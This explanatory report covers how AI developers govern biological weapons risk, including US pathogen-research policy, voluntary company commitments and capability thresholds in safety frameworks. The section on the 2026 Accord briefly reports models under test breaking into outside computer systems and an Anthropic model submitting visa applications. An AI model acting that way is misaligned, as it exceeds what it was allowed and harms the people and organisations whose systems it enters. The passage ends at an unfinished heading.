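# Biosecurity governance for AI developers: voluntary commitments, pre-release testing and work with scientists on pathogen risks

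## Dual-use biology and why AI companies became involved

Biosecurity governance for AI developers covers the promises, tests, safeguards and laws meant to keep AI models from helping someone make a pathogen or a toxin. Most of it dates from 2023 or later, and AI companies wrote much of it themselves. But biologists have argued for fifty years about the underlying problem, that research useful to medicine could also be used to make weapons. The rules they arrived at help explain why AI companies had so little law to follow.

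Biosafety means preventing accidents, for example by using ventilated cabinets, protective clothing and sealed rooms to keep a laboratory's pathogens away from its staff and neighbours. Biosecurity concerns people who mean harm. The current American rulebook, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), defines it as the protection of dangerous agents, and of critical materials and information, against theft, misuse and intentional release. The inclusion of information matters for AI companies because it is most of what a chatbot can supply.

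Dual-use research has a good purpose, but its results could also be used to cause harm. Someone designing a vaccine has to know how a virus escapes the immune system, and so would someone who wanted to defeat the vaccine. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a case in which researchers took only hours to turn a model for finding medicines into one that listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules.

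Two kinds of AI model are used in biology. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the current limit of capability, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It can explain a paper, help plan an experiment or suggest why one failed, and anyone who can type a question can use it. A biological model learns from data such as DNA or protein sequences and produces biological results, such as the predicted shape of a protein or a new DNA sequence. It is of little use to a person who cannot judge those results. Evo 2, one of the best-known biological models, learned from about nine trillion DNA base pairs.

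A handful of companies build frontier models, whereas Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Scientists have begun to set their own norms for these tools. The distinction between frontier models and biological tools is also becoming less clear. The same review reports that Claude, a general-purpose model, has designed protein binders (molecules that attach to a chosen target) that worked in laboratory tests.

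### How biologists governed dangerous research

In 1974 American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to its estimated risk, but that some experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. Those guidelines are still in force, though NIH proposes in its *Request for Comment* (2026) to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards.

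The Asilomar conference showed that scientists could pause research voluntarily, and people who want AI researchers to regulate themselves often cite it. However, the meeting dealt with accidents, and its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so it produced only biosafety rules. Those rules lasted because a funder adopted them.

The next big dispute was about deliberate misuse. By 2011 two teams, one under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and one under Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. NIH funded both projects. That December a federal advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in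 this research, but it lasted about a year. In March the board examined revised manuscripts and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals published both papers in full.

Two difficulties from that episode have come back with AI. First, the board did not weigh the danger until the experiments were finished and the manuscripts written. Second, nobody had a way to get the details left out of a partial publication to scientists with a legitimate use for them. AI companies now face much the same problem when they try to give working biologists access to capabilities that they block for everyone else.

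To address the first difficulty, the United States moved review earlier, to the funding decision. A 2012 policy required agencies to check the projects they funded against a list of 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment, and a 2014 policy gave universities part of this work. Later in 2014, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. In 2017, case-by-case review replaced the pause. A 2024 policy merged the separate systems, and a year later Executive Order 14292 called for that policy to be replaced.

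That replacement came on 20 July 2026 and bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research fits the definition if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". Projects that might fit the definition go to a new independent review body before an agency can fund them. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

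The new policy replaces fixed lists with judgements about risk, and much of the criticism follows from that choice. The Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other critics object to the limits themselves, fearing they will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

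### Why these rules barely reach an AI company

The government enforces nearly all of this oversight through funding. The NIH guidelines are a "term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026). The July 2026 policy binds researchers who receive or apply for federal life-sciences funds, the institutions that employ them, and the agencies that pay. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The policy also covers some privately funded work, because an institution with any federal life-sciences funding must report risky projects that others pay for. An institution with no such funding is "strongly encouraged" to comply and warned that not doing so may count against it if it later seeks federal funds or contracts. According to a footnote, stopping this research everywhere would require further legislation.

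A company that trains AI models with its investors' money has no grant to lose under the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research. Even a grant-funded company's AI work would mostly fall outside the policy, because the prohibition exempts purely computational research, including software that designs novel biological agents, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". The rules start to apply when someone proposes to make such an agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor computational developments, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a funding ban. Some laws apply regardless of funding, notably the Select Agent regulations, but they govern who may possess and transfer listed pathogens and toxins, which a chatbot developer does not keep.

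The company therefore holds the controls that matter for a model: what goes into the training data, which questions the model refuses, and who gets access. Pressure to use these controls grew in 2023. Chan and colleagues trace the question back to a classroom exercise at MIT, in which chatbots took less than an hour to name candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest ways to obtain them. The same year, a White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to biological and other mass-casualty weapons. Before a model's release, only its developer could run such evaluations or let someone else run them.

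### Two ways AI could add risk

The first way is to let less skilled people do more. A biology graduate with bad intentions and no mentor might ask a frontier model to explain, plan and troubleshoot as a mentor would. Uplift is the term for how much better a person does with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. Because people with some training far outnumber experts, a small uplift across the whole group could matter a good deal.

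*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a scenario in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. In this scenario, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends heavily on how deadly a rare event would be. Six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, with wide uncertainty.

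The second way is to let experts do worse things. These users already have a laboratory and the training to work in it, and the model adds speed, knowledge from a neighbouring field, or a design not found in nature. Biological models matter most here. Scientists have used Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them were viable. No published study has shown an AI-designed new human pathogen, and Chan and colleagues stress that turning a novel sequence into a dangerous organism takes many separate achievements. They also observe that states may gain less than novices relative to what they can already do, but that the consequences are larger in absolute terms.

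There is a little evidence about who attempts such misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the users in two of these cases were researchers who wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic connected the five cases with state actors of concern who routinely get around its access controls, and did not read them as a sign of imminent attack. Five cases that one company happened to catch cannot establish which path is more dangerous, but they are a reason not to consider only amateurs.

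### The hands-on-skill argument

The main reason for doubt is that biology requires practical laboratory work. Growing an organism, keeping it alive and noticing when a culture has gone wrong depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and find hard to write down. The work also takes materials and equipment, and some suppliers question buyers. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that killed people with the chemical sarin, also tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s. It had money, premises and scientifically trained members, but those attempts caused no known deaths.

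Recent evidence partly supports the doubters. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI provides uplift mainly in digital tasks, while controlled laboratory trials still find physical execution a substantial barrier. They also cite a reply from researchers who think the barrier is overstated and show that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. Accurate guidance does not establish that a novice could carry out the procedure, but laboratory robots are taking over some of the manual steps, so the barrier may fall.

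The argument also applies to only one of the two paths. Lack of bench skill holds back amateurs, but not trained virologists or state laboratories. Anyone who finds the argument wholly reassuring is in effect assuming that such people either do not want to cause harm or would get nothing useful from a model.

### How experts divide

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A post about the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, reports that participants expected those abilities no earlier than 2030, although models already had some of them.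 It also reports that the experts' estimates fell close to their original level when they assumed safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders.

Some of the disagreement may come from missing evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later exercise in which forecasts of biological risk moved into a much narrower range after respondents saw the results of a laboratory trial. However, respondents also saw one another's forecasts, which tends to bring forecasts closer together even without new evidence.

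The most quoted recent figure comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations through professional networks and received 111 completed responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. All respondents were based in the United States, and 87% had worked or were working for its government. The optional section on chemical and biological weapons was answered by 25 people.

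Respondents chose from set answers about AI's effect on the bioweapons threat. A third (33%) said that AI already "meaningfully" increases the risk of bioweapon development, 37% said that it will within two to three years, and 12% thought it unlikely ever to do so. So few people answered that 33% is about eight of them and 12% is three. The options did not quantify "meaningfully", so someone who pictured a slight rise could choose the same answer as someone who pictured a tenfold rise. Everyone saw the options in the same order, and the institute acknowledges that its sample probably overrepresents people who already see AI as an important policy issue. Bettelheim and Owens nevertheless reported the combined 70% as the finding of a survey of more than 100 experts.

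The written answers show more clearly where respondents disagreed. They generally accepted that AI can help design pathogens, but many denied that design is the bottleneck. One called it "not nearly as important as the ability to actually grow pathogens". Respondents also disagreed about whether small groups or state programmes are the main threat.

Views of the risk seem to vary by profession. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who was surprised to find more agreement on the risk than in most conversations with people who build biological models or have laboratory experience. Hopkins misremembered the figure for "already" as 70%, when the report has 33%, so the real gap may be smaller. People with laboratory experience may be less alarmed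 because they have seen their own experiments fail.

### The organisations involved

AI companies acted while this argument was still unresolved, and a few organisations now do much of the work alongside them. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which developers share safety research. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, including biological ones.

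The rest are independent. SecureBio is an American nonprofit that writes tests of what models know about biology. RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, studies how much models would help an attacker. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, runs a biosecurity programme in Washington that brings together AI developers, biologists and governments. IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, grew out of NTI's work. It promotes synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA and RNA check their orders and customers.

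## What the companies have promised

Governments began by asking developers for promises, because developers hold the key controls over frontier models. AI companies have signed three main sets of voluntary commitments: one at the White House in 2023, one at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
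| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | Seven companies in July, eight more in September | 16 companies at first, others later | Six companies |
| Biology | Named, as a weapons risk | Not named | Named, in a list of areas to monitor |
| Testing before release | Yes in the fact sheet, less clear in the full text | Yes | Not stated; monitoring during training and deployment |
| Sharing | Public reports; a forum for companies, open to governments | A public safety framework; more detail for home governments "as appropriate" | Reports to the company's own board |
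| Who checks | Outside experts help with testing; nobody checks compliance | Each company explains what part outsiders play, if any | An internal team, an auditor the company hires, a board committee |
| What a bad result leads to | Not stated | The company's own procedure, up to not releasing the model | The company fixes the "issues" |
| Penalty for breaking the pledge | None | None | None |

### The White House commitments of 2023

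In May 2023 President Biden called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. By 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had agreed to the same eight commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed in September.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* cover biology in the first commitment, where companies promise internal and external red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The companies agree to pay particular attention to ways a model could "lower barriers to entry" for developing, designing, acquiring or using biological, chemical or radiological weapons. That wording applies more clearly to a model that gives an amateur new skills than to one that gives an expert a new design.

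In the White House's fact sheet for the July announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), companies agree to test their systems "before their release", partly with independent experts. The text of the commitment calls for red-teaming "for all major public releases" but sets no deadline for finishing it. Neither document specifies a result that would stop a release. A company could therefore find that its model gives a novice real help with a pathogen, release it anyway, and still have kept the letter of the first commitment.

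Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models that are "overall more powerful" than the company's current best. A smaller model that was weaker overall but better at biology would not be covered.

The companies agreed to set up or join a forum to exchange information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum followed within a week. They also promised to publish reports on major new models, including the results of safety tests "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Biology needs some such exception, since a detailed account of what a model got right could be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. But the company decides what to leave out, so outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld a result out of caution or to avoid embarrassment.

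The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The 2023 text did not specify what a company should do about a bad result. Sixteen companies addressed this in May 2024, when they agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The group was more international than the first and included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Others, including Nvidia, had joined by February 2025.

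Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to assess its models against those thresholds before deployment. In the strongest commitment in the three sets, each company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below a threshold.

But the company controls every step that leads to that sentence. It chooses which severe risks to cover, and the text does not mention biology. It sets the threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether the model has crossed it and whether the company's safeguards bring the risk back down. It may change its approach if it explains the change in public.

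Companies agreed to report publicly on how they carry this out, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should share what they cannot publish with trusted bodies such as their home government, defined as that of the country where the company is headquartered. The text therefore gives a French ministry no claim to the unpublished details of an American company's model, even if millions of French people use it.

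The Seoul text required every signatory to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it manages severe risks, before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. This was one demand that anyone could check.

### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a two-page document, one page of which is signatures. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets of commitments, did not sign this one. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI.

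The Accord followed a series of incidents in which models under test broke into outside computer systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects those incidents to the promise that models will not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Biosecurity appears once, in a list of areas to monitor that also includes cybersecurity and chemical threats.

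The core of the Accord is four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces almost word for word. To see how they would work for biology, suppose a company testing a new model finds that it helps users solve problems in a virology experiment far better than its predecessor did.

The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. Staff at this level run the biological tests, operate the filters and watch for misuse after release. They would record the result and decide whether it was a problem, and would have to use the company's own threshold because the Accord contains none.

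The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any faults. In this case, the team might ask whether the testers had switched off the model's refusals, since a model that refuses to answer can appear less capable than it is. If the company had added a filter in response to the result, the team would also check that the filter caught what it should.

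For the third layer, the company brings in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the same controls operate "as intended". The company itself decides what the controls are intended to do. If it set its threshold too high for any foreseeable model to reach, an auditor could still truthfully report that the controls operate as intended. A better auditor might employ biologists and repeat the tests, but the companies did not promise to hire an auditor that does this.

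The fourth layer is a committee of independent members of the company's board. It receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and it must make sure the company deals with any problems. The Accord does not require the company to tell a government, another developer or the public about the virology result, or to hold the model back while the committee considers it.

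Each company must therefore still decide which biological tests to run, what score counts as an issue, how to fix it and how soon, and how much the auditor may see. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* covers a separate, voluntary pre-release review that Trump set up by executive order in June 2026. A company can submit a model to that review, but the Accord does not depend on it.

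The signatories set dates for some of their commitments on 3 December 2026, when they met the White House task force that oversees AI policy. According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. Each should also announce a process for introducing its internal controls by then. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

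The scope of the controls is also unsettled. The White House statement refers to "critical areas", and *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that these have not yet been fully defined. They will probably include biology, since the Accord mentions biosecurity, but how much a company must do about it is still undecided.

The task force has begun to ask for things that the Accord leaves out. In October it told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It was responding to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. A high score on a biology test would probably not count as rogue behaviour, because the model would only have answered the questions it was given. The task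 force may address biology separately later. It has commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, with biosecurity and dual-use applications as one of its three subjects (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

### Whether companies kept their earlier promises

Companies have a mixed record on earlier pledges, and much of it is hard to see from outside. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government's testing institute examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from the following April that three of the four had yet to provide access. Less than six months had passed, so practical arrangements may explain some of the delay, but models came out in the meantime.

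*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories of the 2023 pledges on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. A zero means the company had published no evidence of protecting its weights, though it may have protected them well. Weight security matters for biology because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

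The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) found that twelve companies had published one. It lists six others that had not, despite their commitments: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung, both among the original sixteen, appear in neither group.

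Companies do not always follow the frameworks they publish. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, give the example of xAI. It promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. An earlier draft of the framework also contained specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version.

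### How good the frameworks are

Most of the SaferAI study is about what the twelve frameworks commit companies to do. The researchers based their 65 weighted criteria on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A score of 10% meant the company had barely acknowledged the point, 25% that it had partly addressed it, and 50% that it had dealt with it moderately well. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two more reviewed every score.

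The median framework scored 18%, between "barely" and "partly". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers qualify G42's third place by noting that SaferAI helped to write its framework. They also calculated that a company adopting the best provision among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so an unrealistic standard only partly explains the low scores.

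Two of the weak points matter particularly for biology. The first is that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers wanted something like a probability of a given number of deaths, but companies tended to write that a risk must not be "severe" or must stay "acceptable". Without a figure or a described scenario, two people at the same company could in good faith reach opposite conclusions from the same virology result.

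The other weak point is oversight, which the Accord is meant to supply. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. Among the six companies that later signed the Accord, the governance scores were 49% for Anthropic, 35% for OpenAI, 23% for Nvidia, 16% for xAI, 15% for Meta and 12% for Google DeepMind. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories already followed several of the Accord's practices and that the top developers had internal controls in place. This is consistent with the low scores, because only the first layer existed before the Accord. If companies build the other three, most will be adding something their published frameworks barely mentioned.

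A low score means that a reader of the framework cannot predict what the company will do, not that the company tests its models badly. Stelling and colleagues scored only the framework documents, so a company with careful biologists and a vague policy would score poorly. They also checked whether a framework contained a threshold, but not whether the threshold was in the right place. A company could therefore score well with a biological threshold that was far too high.

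The scores also combine every kind of severe risk. Frameworks typically cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, so a company that handles biology well may still lose marks for neglecting loss of control. Assessments that look beyond the frameworks produce different rankings. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, though the two are almost level in the SaferAI study. The scores are also becoming outdated, as Anthropic replaced its assessed policy in February 2026.

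### The case for voluntary pledges, and against

The most obvious argument for pledges is speed. Companies signed a list of pledges that covered biological weapons less than three months after Biden met with four chief executives, whereas the US government took about fifteen years after the H5N1 dispute to ban funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

Supporters of voluntary commitments can also point out that the people who knew most about testing models for dangerous capabilities in 2023 worked for the companies. The 2023 text describes this testing as "an open area of scientific inquiry". If a law had required a particular biology test that year, that test might now measure the wrong thing, whereas a company can change its tests with each model.

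Pledges can also make later rules easier to adopt. The companies that signed in 2023 described their commitments as a step towards a legal regime, and the Accord's signatories accept that turning its measures into law may make sense. The European Union and California have already built the frameworks into their rules. When one company commits to a measure, others also find it harder to tell legislators that the measure is impractical.

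The signatories, however, set their own terms. Their frameworks repeatedly use phrases such as "as appropriate" and "may consider" when describing decisions that would disadvantage the company, such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may be sensible while the science is uncertain, but it leaves outsiders with little to hold a company to. Several companies also measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors have released. If all do, each can relax its standards because another has, and biological risk can rise even if every company keeps its commitments.

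Pledges also bind only the companies that choose to sign them. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, had neither joined the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks when the SaferAI researchers did their assessment. An attacker can choose the model with the fewest safeguards, so careful companies reduce the risk by less than their market share would suggest.

Turning promises into law does not automatically solve the problem either. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their promises but also to make vaguer ones.

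People who attended the Accord's signing disagreed about how much it had achieved. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the agreement "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei also told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

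Amodei's description seems more accurate. Outsiders have been able to hold companies only to pledges with a specific deliverable and date, such as the Seoul promise to publish a framework. The December deadlines make part of the Accord similarly checkable, since it will be clear whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. But the company can keep the auditor's report private, so outsiders may not learn what the audit found about a model's biological abilities.

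## Capability thresholds for biological risk

Most of the thresholds for biological risk that companies promised at Seoul are capability thresholds, meaning preset levels of ability at which a company says it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Anthropic has since revised its policy eight times, including five times in 2026, and the revisions are an unusually detailed public record of how a company handles a threshold as its models approach it.

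### The if-then logic

Anthropic (2026) described the policy's original idea as a set of "if-then" commitments when it announced version 3.0. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a science graduate make a known pathogen, and tests each new model for it. If the model has the ability, the company applies safeguards it has already chosen, such as filters on dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model weights.

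A promise to add safeguards if models became dangerous suited the situation in 2023, when nobody knew which model would be the first to do so. It required little of developers while models were harmless. It also gave staff a deadline, because the safeguards had to be ready before the first model that needed them. Anthropic says this pressure led it to develop its classifiers, which are separate AI models that read questions and answers and block dangerous content.

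Testing is the weak point of capability thresholds. Solving a problem shows that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly. Anthropic also worried that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or raise false alarms. In October 2024 it stopped relying on them and required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. If they could not, the company required the safeguards even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Companies describe this situation as being unable to "rule out" a capability.

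### How companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic background.

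A model reaches the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would let this team manage the whole project, from design to use, without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred.

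The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices with some relevant training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention, given the right equipment. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at High until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For a model at Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

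The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches this level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional expected harm. The company also sets a lower alert threshold, which is a test result suggesting that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The alert gives the company time to prepare safeguards.

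| Threshold | Whose ability | Compared with | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | No baseline stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI High | Novices with some relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
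| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or the model working without people | No baseline stated | A highly dangerous new threat, or full production of a regulated or novel one |
| Google DeepMind critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | No baseline stated | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

AI could add risk by helping less skilled people do more or by helping experts do worse things. The lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI correspond to the first path, and the upper ones mostly correspond to the second. Only OpenAI's definitions also cover a model that needs no skilled person. That provision could become more important as laboratory robots take over manual work.

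A fixed baseline year keeps a company from excusing a dangerous model by arguing that competitors' models are nearly as dangerous. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is the stricter of the two in the table because it predates ChatGPT, so it counts nearly everything modern chatbots have added.

The thresholds also differ in how severe the harm must be. Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, requires a weapon that could do as much damage as a pandemic that killed millions. A model that let a team design a new agent capable of killing 50,000 people might fall short of CB-2, yet OpenAI could reasonably classify it as Critical.

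None of the definitions specifies how much help is too much. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's "significantly help" has the same problem. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's scenario, a model enables an extra ten in every hundred science and engineering graduates, and neither wording settles whether that would meet the threshold.

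Other companies build their frameworks differently. Meta's, published in February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the abilities that would cause them. Meta promises to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such an outcome, and not to release one that would only provide significant help. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, screens models for warning signs and then grades the risk from low to critical. Under xAI's framework, from August 2025, a model passes if it answers fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions. This tests the model's safeguards rather than its abilities, so a model that knows a great deal about pathogens could pass and still help a user who found a way around its refusals.

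### The first activations, in 2025

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy at the time required them for any model that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Earlier models had ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic tested Opus 4 with virology questions, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and trials of how much it helped people plan to acquire a weapon. According to the model's *System card*, the company applied the ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

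Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki that Opus 4 had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had. He said that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Anthropic had not shown that a novice could do it.

OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out long tasks for a user. In June, it had warned that it expected forthcoming models to reach High in biology. At launch, it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as High and switched on the corresponding safeguards.

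In both cases a company accepted a burden on evidence it considered inconclusive, as a precautionary rule is meant to require. A mistaken activation annoys legitimate biologists but can be reversed, whereas the consequences of mistakenly not activating might be irreversible. But the announcements were less informative than they seemed, because "we cannot rule it out" could apply to a nearly harmless model or a very dangerous one. A legislator could not tell from either announcement how urgent the problem was.

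Anthropic has since become more definite about the lower threshold, CB-1. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, it concludes that the model has CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it "could meaningfully help" someone with basic training make a known weapon. According to its transparency page, the company also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model, although Sonnet is not its most capable line. The dispute is therefore now about CB-2.

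### What version 3.0 changed

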